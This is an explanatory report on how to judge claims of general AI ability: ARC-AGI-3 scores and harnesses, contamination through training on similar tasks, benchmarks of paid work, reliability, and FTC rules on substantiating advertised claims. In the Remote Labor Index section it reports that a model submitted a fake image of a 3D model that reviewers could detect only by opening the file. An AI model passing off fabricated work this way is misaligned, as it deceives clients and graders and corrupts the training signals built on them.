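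*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. This example is more mixed. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked from, yet the harness helped in one and was useless in the other. The 97.1% also shows that Opus could read the grid and choose good moves once someone had given it a suitable way of working. A tester who had tried only one of the two games would have badly misjudged the system.

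By July, a harness called Schema had almost solved the public set using existing models with unchanged weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 98.98%, and Sol scored 95.35%. If a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result, which raised the average. Even so, Sol had scored only 13.3% on the same games in the standard harness. Part of Astra's advance may be that it no longer needs a person to prescribe this method.

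An agent can score well without a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open model, runs on a single graphics processor, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas for each game, and nobody trained its weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, most of them made by a person. Such a score measures both the designer's understanding of the games and the model's ability to learn.

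### A better learner or a better-prepared one?

Astra's scores could reflect a real improvement in learning unfamiliar rules or training on similar games. In February 2026 Chollet predicted that models would saturate the benchmark in "about one year". He added that scores would rise quickly if large developers targeted it directly, as he believed they had done with its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2. Astra reached 99.9% about seven months later. That fast rise is consistent with targeting, but faster general progress would also explain it.

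The games would be easy to turn into RL environments. They have fixed rules and a clear winning condition, a developer can restart them at will, and the software runs at more than 1,000 frames per second. They meet all of Karpathy's conditions and Patel's requirement that a task be grindable. A developer could ask a model to invent thousands of similar games, then train on those without seeing any of the private games.

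ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt did not give the colour code or name the benchmark. The model had evidently learned from ARC-AGI material. But it could have learned the code from web pages during pretraining, so the trace does not show that Google trained it on artificial puzzles.

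OpenAI's disclosures about Astra do not settle the matter. OpenAI says that its harness changed two settings and that these changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement covers the software around the model, not the training data. The public summary of Astra's training does not list the RL environments, and the launch announcement does not mention whether any of them were puzzle games. OpenAI was more open in December 2024, when its o3 model set a record on the original ARC-AGI. The company told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of that benchmark's public training tasks.

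There is good evidence that Astra's gain is real. The semi-private games differ from the public ones, so Astra could not have scored so well by memorising the demonstration set. It scored far higher than Sol in the same standard harness. In the recorded games, Astra also formed theories about the rules and used them to plan, which earlier models rarely managed. Even a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have to discover the rules of each new one.

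Practice on similar games would, however, limit what can be inferred from the score about other work. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, practice in a simulated shop helped greatly with harder tasks in the same shop but did little for most other environments. If OpenAI trained Astra on games much like these, the private games are like the harder shopping tasks, left out of training but similar to what was in it. On present evidence, Astra is much better than its predecessors at learning small, rule-based games, but this doesn't show whether it is equally good at learning an unfamiliar job. OpenAI could test that by retraining the model without any puzzle games and testing it again, though this would be very expensive.

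ARC Prize's safeguards would not detect this kind of preparation. ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but practice on similar games could raise both. Its April paper also says the private games are significantly more difficult, while its current testing policy says the public ones are. Sol did better on the public set. Until ARC Prize resolves this contradiction, outsiders cannot tell what gap between the two scores to expect without overfitting.

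ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, but not AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI ...", TNW reported. This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires the ability to learn any human skill. A system that fails to learn the benchmark's games lacks some of that ability, but learning them demonstrates it only for games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

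### When are held-out questions a real test?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a way to measure how much the distinction between training and test questions matters. They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions, as usual. They train another copy, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Both copies then take the test, and the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is:

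OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) ÷ oracle's score

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on home-made puzzle games and another on a benchmark's private games. The first copy then scores 90% on the private games and the second scores 92%. The OPG is (92 − 90) ÷ 92, or about 2%, so training on the home-made games was almost as useful as training on the private ones. If the first copy had scored only 30%, the OPG would be about 67%, and the private games would require much that the model had not learned from the home-made ones.

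Chen and colleagues measured the OPG for two small versions of Qwen2.5 on three sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The OPG ranged from −0.77% to 1.07% with reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger model scored 91.72% after training on the training questions and 91.87% after training on the test questions. The OPG also stayed below 2% with another training method, another family of models and questions from other fields. It was much larger with supervised fine-tuning, between about 5% and 36%.

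They conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from familiarity with one kind of question. But a small gap has two possible explanations, and the OPG alone cannot show which is correct. The model may have learned a method that works equally well on every question of that type, which would be a success, or the test questions may be too similar to the training questions to reveal a weakness.

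The supervised results are also a weak comparison because the training itself lowered scores in five of eight cases, even though it included the test questions. On one mathematics set, the smaller model's score fell from 62.2% to 40.0%.

Chen and colleagues therefore added stress tests, which give a better idea of what the models had learned. In one, they trained separate copies of the larger model on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. The copies all averaged between 78.6% and 80.1% across the levels, but these averages hid a difference on the hardest problems. There, the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52%, no better than before training, while the copy trained on the hardest scored 64%. Some of that lead came from testing the second copy on problems it had practised. On new problems of the same difficulty, the copy trained on the hardest problems scored 52.5% and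 the other 50%.

Chen and colleagues tested how models perform as questions become less like their training set. They trained models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then sorted other problems into five groups by how much their wording resembled the training set.

| Similarity to the training problems | Change, smaller model | Change, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar | +2.25 points | +7.25 points |
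| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Least similar | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Each group contained only 80 problems, so the larger model's loss in the final group amounts to two problems. The steady decline in both models is more convincing than any single figure. A benchmark drawn only from the first group would have shown a 7-point improvement but not the loss in the final group.

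Scores dropped most when the researchers replaced a familiar rule with an invented one. The number 12 is 2² × 3, and the usual way to count its divisors is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. One question included an instruction to add the two numbers instead, so the correct answer was 5, but the model still answered 6. On a set of such questions, the larger model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones.

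Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered questions and found about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions cannot explain most of the drop. But Chen and colleagues report no score for the models before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training caused the problem. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a player to follow unfamiliar rules, and Astra's success on it suggests that frontier models may have largely overcome this weakness, at least in games. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate an OPG for Astra because that would require training copies of the model.

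### What should a developer publish with a score?

A table of scores should include a description of the harness used for each one. OpenAI disclosed its harness in a footnote, but a reader who saw only the two numbers would have attributed the whole rise from 7.8% to 99.9% to the new model. A developer comparing two models should either test both in the same harness or label the difference next to the scores.

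The cost and the number of attempts matter too. ARC Prize reports the cost of every run, and the run that scored 99.9% cost less than the one that scored 62.7%. Its policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in its table cost more than $17,000, so either the policy or the practice needs updating. ARC Prize also runs each setting only once. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, so 99.9% is the best of six results that were mostly around 98%. Choosing the best of six makes little difference near the top of the scale, but it could create an apparent lead on a benchmark with scores near 50%.

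Published scores can also change. *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered results, according to TNW. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that model versions and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score, which would help readers tell a correction from a search for a better number.

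Developers should also say in what sense the test was held out. "Private" can mean that the developer has never received the questions, or that it received them under an agreement to delete them. ARC Prize requires such an agreement for its semi-private games and acknowledges that they could leak.

Disclosure of similar training data is the most important item for a claim of general ability, and the only one still missing for Astra. A developer could provide it without publishing its environments, by reporting whether it trained on tasks in the benchmark's format, roughly how many, and whether anyone made them with the benchmark in mind. Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness would be much stronger evidence of general learning if OpenAI reported that Astra had practised on no games of this kind. If Astra had practised on a million, the same score would mainly show how well it learns one type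 of game.

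## Which tasks remain unmet, and what do they show?

Knowing how a developer trained a model helps people interpret its high scores, but a claim of general ability also covers tasks where the scores are low or missing. An unmet task is one that the claim implies a system can do but that nobody has shown it doing reliably. How much an unmet task matters depends on the claim's wording. One failure refutes a claim to match every human ability, but a critic would have to find failures across roughly half of all economically valuable work to show that a system misses the standard in OpenAI's charter.

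### The average and the floor

Suppose testers divide work into ten kinds. System A succeeds at 98% of tasks in eight kinds and 40% in the other two, so its average is (8 × 98 + 2 × 40) ÷ 10, or 86.4%. Its floor, meaning its lowest result, is 40%. System B succeeds at 86.4% of tasks in every kind.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Floor | 40% | 86.4% |
| At least 90% on most kinds of work? | yes | no |
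| At least 80% on every kind of work? | no | yes |
| Chance of completing a project that needs one task of each kind | 14% | 23% |

The two systems have the same average, but each passes a standard that the other fails. If successes are independent, as in the last row, A's chance of finishing the whole project is 0.98⁸ × 0.40² and B's is 0.864¹⁰. B is more likely to finish, even though A is better at eight of the ten parts.

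The charter's standard also depends on how much each kind of work is worth. If the two kinds of work that A does badly account for 60% of all wages, A does badly at most economically valuable work, even though it does well at eight kinds out of ten.

Real averages hide similar differences. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

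The newer GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls the model bad at software engineering. The benchmark's creators chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and left out government and real estate. They consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their choice suits a benchmark that tracks the best models, but the charter's standard covers the whole economy, so leading on GDPx is only weak evidence that a model meets that standard.

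### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed the model against tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test is generally accepted and that neither Huang nor Brockman named one.

The evidence is uneven. Astra has direct results on unfamiliar games, mathematics, computer use, software engineering and professional work. It came closest to passing a proposed test outright on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9% in one of two harnesses. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The first tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the second tests whether it can originate something its designers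 cannot explain from its design. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

Some proposed tests of general intelligence require a machine to act in the physical world. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A language model can attempt this only by controlling a robot, and recent models have become much better at that. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and reached 43% by November.

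Playground, which evaluates robot-control systems, credits the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots are still unsolved, and the robots are slow.

### Ten tasks from a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

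Of the ten tasks, four are within reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four would challenge the most accomplished people. On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The table lists that verdict along with later and related evidence.

| Task | Level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and the characters' motives | ordinary adult | unmet |
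| Answer similar questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | ordinary adult | unmet |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | ordinary adult | unmet |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | ordinary adult | strong results on some games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | expert | unmet, with some praise from users |
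| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | expert | unmet, though models build large programs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | most accomplished | unmet |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | most accomplished | unmet |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help | most accomplished | disputed |
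| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | most accomplished | strong results on some proofs |

The bet's video-game task, which requires a system to master almost any new game within hours, looks close to being met. ARC Prize found that Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But ARC Prize's games are deliberately simple, and people have discussed Slay the Spire online for years.

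Models have also turned very long proofs into computer-checkable form. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for such proofs. A clarification to the bet sets a different test, which requires a system to succeed on all 20 of 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics. The system would have to cope with other people's notation and omitted steps, not only with a proof that AI helped to write.

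The same result is also relevant to the discovery task, but *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the proof required extensive human guidance over several months. Marcus also knew of no new technique or concept it had produced so far. If he is right, the result meets neither the bet's limit on human help nor its requirement that a discovery be "paradigm-shifting".

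The evidence on legal briefs and code comes mostly from early users. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, praises Astra in OpenAI's announcement for spotting unsupported assumptions, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote. The newsletter Latent Space used Astra to build a working replacement for much of GitHub and Vercel, which store and run code. The newsletter described the replacement as incomplete, and the bet requires code without bugs.

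A system must complete at least eight of the ten tasks, so one that cannot write award-worthy books or screenplays must complete all the others, including the discovery. Very few people could complete eight, so success would be strong evidence of AGI, but failure would not show that a system falls below the level of one well-educated adult, the standard *A Definition of AGI* uses.

Marcus and Brundage also made the bet easier by allowing around $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work for each task. They did this because they want to know what is technically feasible, rather than what a company sells.

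### Work that an employer or client would accept

Tests of paid work are closer to the charter's standard, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes three of them. The last column gives the best score in that table for any of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
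| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical jobs done through a computer's command line | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | complex tasks from 55 professional subfields | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |

In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 吴 (2026) contrasts these results with Astra's near-perfect mathematics scores and concludes that the model approaches or exceeds people when the rules are clear and an answer can be checked, but often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. This fits with which tasks developers can turn into environments. However, Astra also fails more than 40% of the command-line test, where results can be checked, so difficulty matters too. An expert working outside their own field might do worse than Astra on Agents' Last Exam.

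Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the rubric, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI later tested the newest models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one research group cannot represent the economy, but few other benchmarks judge a model's work by what its user would accept from a colleague.

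The Remote Labor Index applies a client's standard to a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

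新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index launched in October 2025, the best system had succeeded on 2.5%. All three July models are older than Astra.

Part of the improvement came from the harness, in which a second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. American export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

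When the researchers replaced the human reviewers with an AI reviewer, it ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. A developer who used an AI grader to train a model on such projects could end up rewarding work that no client would buy.

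新智元 reports that the time a freelancer had needed for a project did not predict whether AI would fail at it, although METR's time horizons might suggest that the longest projects would be the hardest. A horizon in hours, measured mostly on software tasks, is therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work a model can do.

Latent Space judged Astra more favourably. After heavy use, it concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer that could label data, train other models, fix its own failures and direct 20 to 50 other agents at a time, at a cost of about $6 an hour. OpenAI had provided early access and generous usage limits, and AI engineering is one of the fields OpenAI's staff know best how to turn into practice tasks for models. The account is still evidence that a model can do a whole job's worth of tasks in at least one occupation.

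### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can also fall short on tasks it usually gets right. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured models' reliability on questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 problems, each in four close variants, for a total of 544 questions. Models answered each question six times without tools, and the researchers used those answers to estimate the chance that four attempts at all four variants would be correct.

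The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, that chance would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain families, and the models are dependable on most of the others. All five models solved every family at least sometimes, so their failures reflect unreliability and don't show that any task is beyond them.

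The exam does not establish that people are more reliable than the models. Four people each tried one question from every family, but Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to answer the variants or repeat a question. Their average accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' single-try scores. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because a family was kept only if at least three of the four people had solved its question. The selection also disadvantaged the models, since a question was included only if at least one earlier model had failed it.

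Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so many visual errors were to be expected. The gaps were larger on other tests of vision. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported results on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three.

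Those models are now out of date, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of 2,876 visual questions, found that newer models also consistently struggle with things people see easily. Weak vision could affect many office jobs, since misreading a chart can put the wrong numbers into an otherwise excellent report.

### Why a task may be unmet

Some tasks, such as running a business, may remain unmet because the developer has no suitable environment for them. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question, and lost $62,000 in four months. Many new shops lose money, so a single case is weak evidence about AI, but these were errors of judgement that a simulated office might not penalise. Writing award-worthy novels is hard to practise because, although a model can write a thousand novels, the developer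 has no reliable grader to pick the best.

Weak perception is a limit in the model itself. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps much less with images than with text. If a model saw an image clearly but reasoned badly about it, more time to think should help, so the finding suggests that models often fail to extract the information in the first place. A developer would have to improve the part of the network that processes images, or give the model tools to enlarge and measure images.

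A third reason is that the system lacks a tool or permission. Astra cannot make coffee without a robot. It also refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks on software, although OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures that skill, when tested without its safeguards. The task remains unmet for a customer, but the refusal does not show that Astra is unable to do it.

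Some tasks require learning on the job. An assistant may need months to learn which invoices a manager wants to see and which clients must never receive a reminder. Huxiu points out that the notation Astra invents to solve a game is thrown away afterwards and does not help with the next one. Another training environment would not fully solve this problem, because the missing facts are specific to one workplace and may not exist until after the model's release.

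Finally, a task may be unmet because nobody has tested it. The lack of a test is no reason to think a system would fail, but a company's claim of general ability still assumes the system would succeed. Whoever makes the claim should do the testing, since critics could keep adding untested tasks forever.

These reasons also affect how to interpret success on a previously unmet task, since a gain is better evidence of generality if nobody targeted the task. The robot results might be such evidence, since language models overtook systems built for robot control. But if OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models for it, the gain would be another product of targeted training.

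### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People have long complained that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in 2004, and according to an older saying, AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics dismissed its method as brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech also went from central problems of AI to ordinary software.

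Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies the complaint to Marcus. It argues that he helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which describe superintelligence. The hardest tasks do go beyond ordinary human ability, so Marcus can be accused of choosing a demanding test. But he did not invent it after seeing the results. He and Brundage, who was optimistic about AI, published the list in December 2024, well before *A Definition of AGI* and Astra.

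Forrester also wrote its criteria in advance, in August 2025. It finds that Astra builds its own tools, learns within a session and can collaborate, though unreliably. From this it concludes that AGI has arrived. But the first stage in its criteria requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could meet this standard and still be narrow in the usual sense, so Forrester's conclusion is compatible with nearly all the failures described above.

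The argument that unmet tasks are soon met is harder to answer. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt entered a bet that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. People had been naming the problem in advance for decades, so its proof cannot be explained by AI companies choosing whichever famous problems turned out to be easy.

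The pace varies by kind of work, though. Success on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months, but most projects still failed in July. In creative work, *hurtling through 2026* used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to help check forecasts midway through the year. Both models judged that AI clearly could not yet turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired example. An unmet task is therefore a fair objection to a claim about what a system can do today, but weak evidence that its successors will never complete it.

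Marcus compares the Riemann result to Deep Blue's victory, which he considers an amazing achievement that did not generalise. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models also write software and handle office work. But Alpöge relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and business and medicine have nothing comparable.

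Huxiu argues that the continuing disagreement itself proves that AGI has not arrived. This doesn't follow, since much of the disagreement is about definitions.

### Adding up results from several systems

The AGI Society also objects that the impressive recent results come from several systems. In the days around the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The solution is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but Astra deserves credit only for the formalisation and verification.

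The worked example shows how combining different systems' best results can mislead. Suppose system C scores 98% on the two kinds of work where system A scores 40%, but only 40% on two kinds that A does well. A list of the best score for each kind would show 98% on all ten, although each system's lowest score is 40%. News coverage that combines Astra's mathematics, Fable's freelance work and another model's success at a game makes the same error.

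Marcus and Brundage anticipated this. Their bet rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task, since people also prepare before they write a screenplay. A company could reply by putting A and C behind one interface and sending each request to the better of the two. The product would score 98% on all ten kinds of work if the software always chose correctly. The company could fairly claim that score for the product if it tested the combination, but the score would not show that either model had learned all ten kinds, or that the pair could handle an eleventh.

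## When does an overstated capability claim break the law?

In the United States, a company that advertises a score for its product must have the test results before the advertisement appears. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, applies this rule to any claim specific enough to check. It generally ignores boasts that customers do not take seriously. Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) can fall into either category, depending on their wording and context.

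### Facts, opinions and puffery

The FTC (1983) told Congress in a letter that a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what that consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the statement deceived anyone. It considers the intended audience, so it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

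Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary customers discount. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal appeals court that recognised two forms: a boast so inflated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" resembles the second form.

Advertisers need no evidence for puffery. But ANA (2024), a legal outline from an American advertisers' association, warns that the same words can be puffery in one advertisement and an objective claim in another. In a 1978 case, a company argued that nobody would take the phrase "electronic miracle" literally in an advertisement for a television antenna. The FTC disagreed because the advertisement also made specific, grossly exaggerated claims, and the phrase made them more believable.

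Calling a claim an opinion does not always protect it. The FTC can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

### Evidence before the claim

Under FTC (1984) policy, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. The FTC reasoned that a specific claim implies the company has evidence, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none.

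Suppose a company advertises that its AI agent completes 90% of expense claims correctly, tests the agent for the first time a month later, and gets 92%. The claim was true, but the company still broke the law by making it without evidence. The FTC would probably not sue, because it considers later proof when deciding whether to bring a case.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim needs tests that prove it. Companies also need evidence for what their advertisements imply, so a company that tests its model on spreadsheets and advertises it for "office work" needs evidence about the rest of office work too.

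### Workado's 98% claim

The FTC's case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, concerned a tool that was trained for academic text but sold for nearly all kinds of text. The tool, AI Content Detector, estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a passage. Limited use was free, and for about a year from September 2023 Workado also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then published it online.

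| | What Workado advertised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | blog posts, Wikipedia, essays and more | abstracts of research papers |
| AI systems it could detect | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others | training covered only ChatGPT's writing |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | at best 74.5% on non-academic text |

The students had tested their model properly, using texts from outside the training data, trying both academic and non-academic writing, and publishing all the results. Workado ran no tests of its own. It took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and used it to sell the detector to marketers. The figure did come from texts outside the training data, but they were the same kind of texts as those used in training.

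The complaint also alleges that the model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages among the non-academic texts. The 74.5% figure measures accuracy on human and AI writing combined. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or 95.8%, of the human texts correctly. It would then rarely have mislabeled human writing as AI-written but would have missed nearly half of the AI-written text.

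The FTC blurred this distinction in its publicity. Its April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and the agency's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss", although a coin toss would also have flagged half of the human texts. The case against Workado does not depend on the 53% figure, since 74.5% is already far below the accuracy it advertised.

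The commissioners voted 3–0 for a final order after a public comment period, and the FTC announced it on August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Workado may now advertise the effectiveness of an AI-detection product only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. It must also keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), the company neither admits nor denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

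The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) lists the settlement's other terms. Workado must post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

The FTC did not object to narrow training itself. If the students' model had scored 98% on blog posts and advertisements, Workado could have advertised that score, although its statement about the training material would still have been false. By the same reasoning, the developer of a model trained in a limited set of reinforcement-learning environments may advertise it for other work if tests show that its skills transfer, but success in the training environments alone does not justify the claim.

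### Claims to match a professional

DoNotPay made a claim closer to those about AGI when it advertised its online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify subscribers.

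The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that a product "performs a Professional Service like a professional in the relevant field" without adequate evidence. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Professional services under the order include law, accounting, computer services, design and scientific research, which covers much of what AI developers now advertise. The order binds only DoNotPay, which did not admit the allegations, but it indicates what evidence the FTC would expect from other companies.

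### Claims made to investors

Exaggerating to investors can have heavier consequences than exaggerating to customers. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on clients' data to predict which companies were about to succeed, but it lacked that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its service as providing "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

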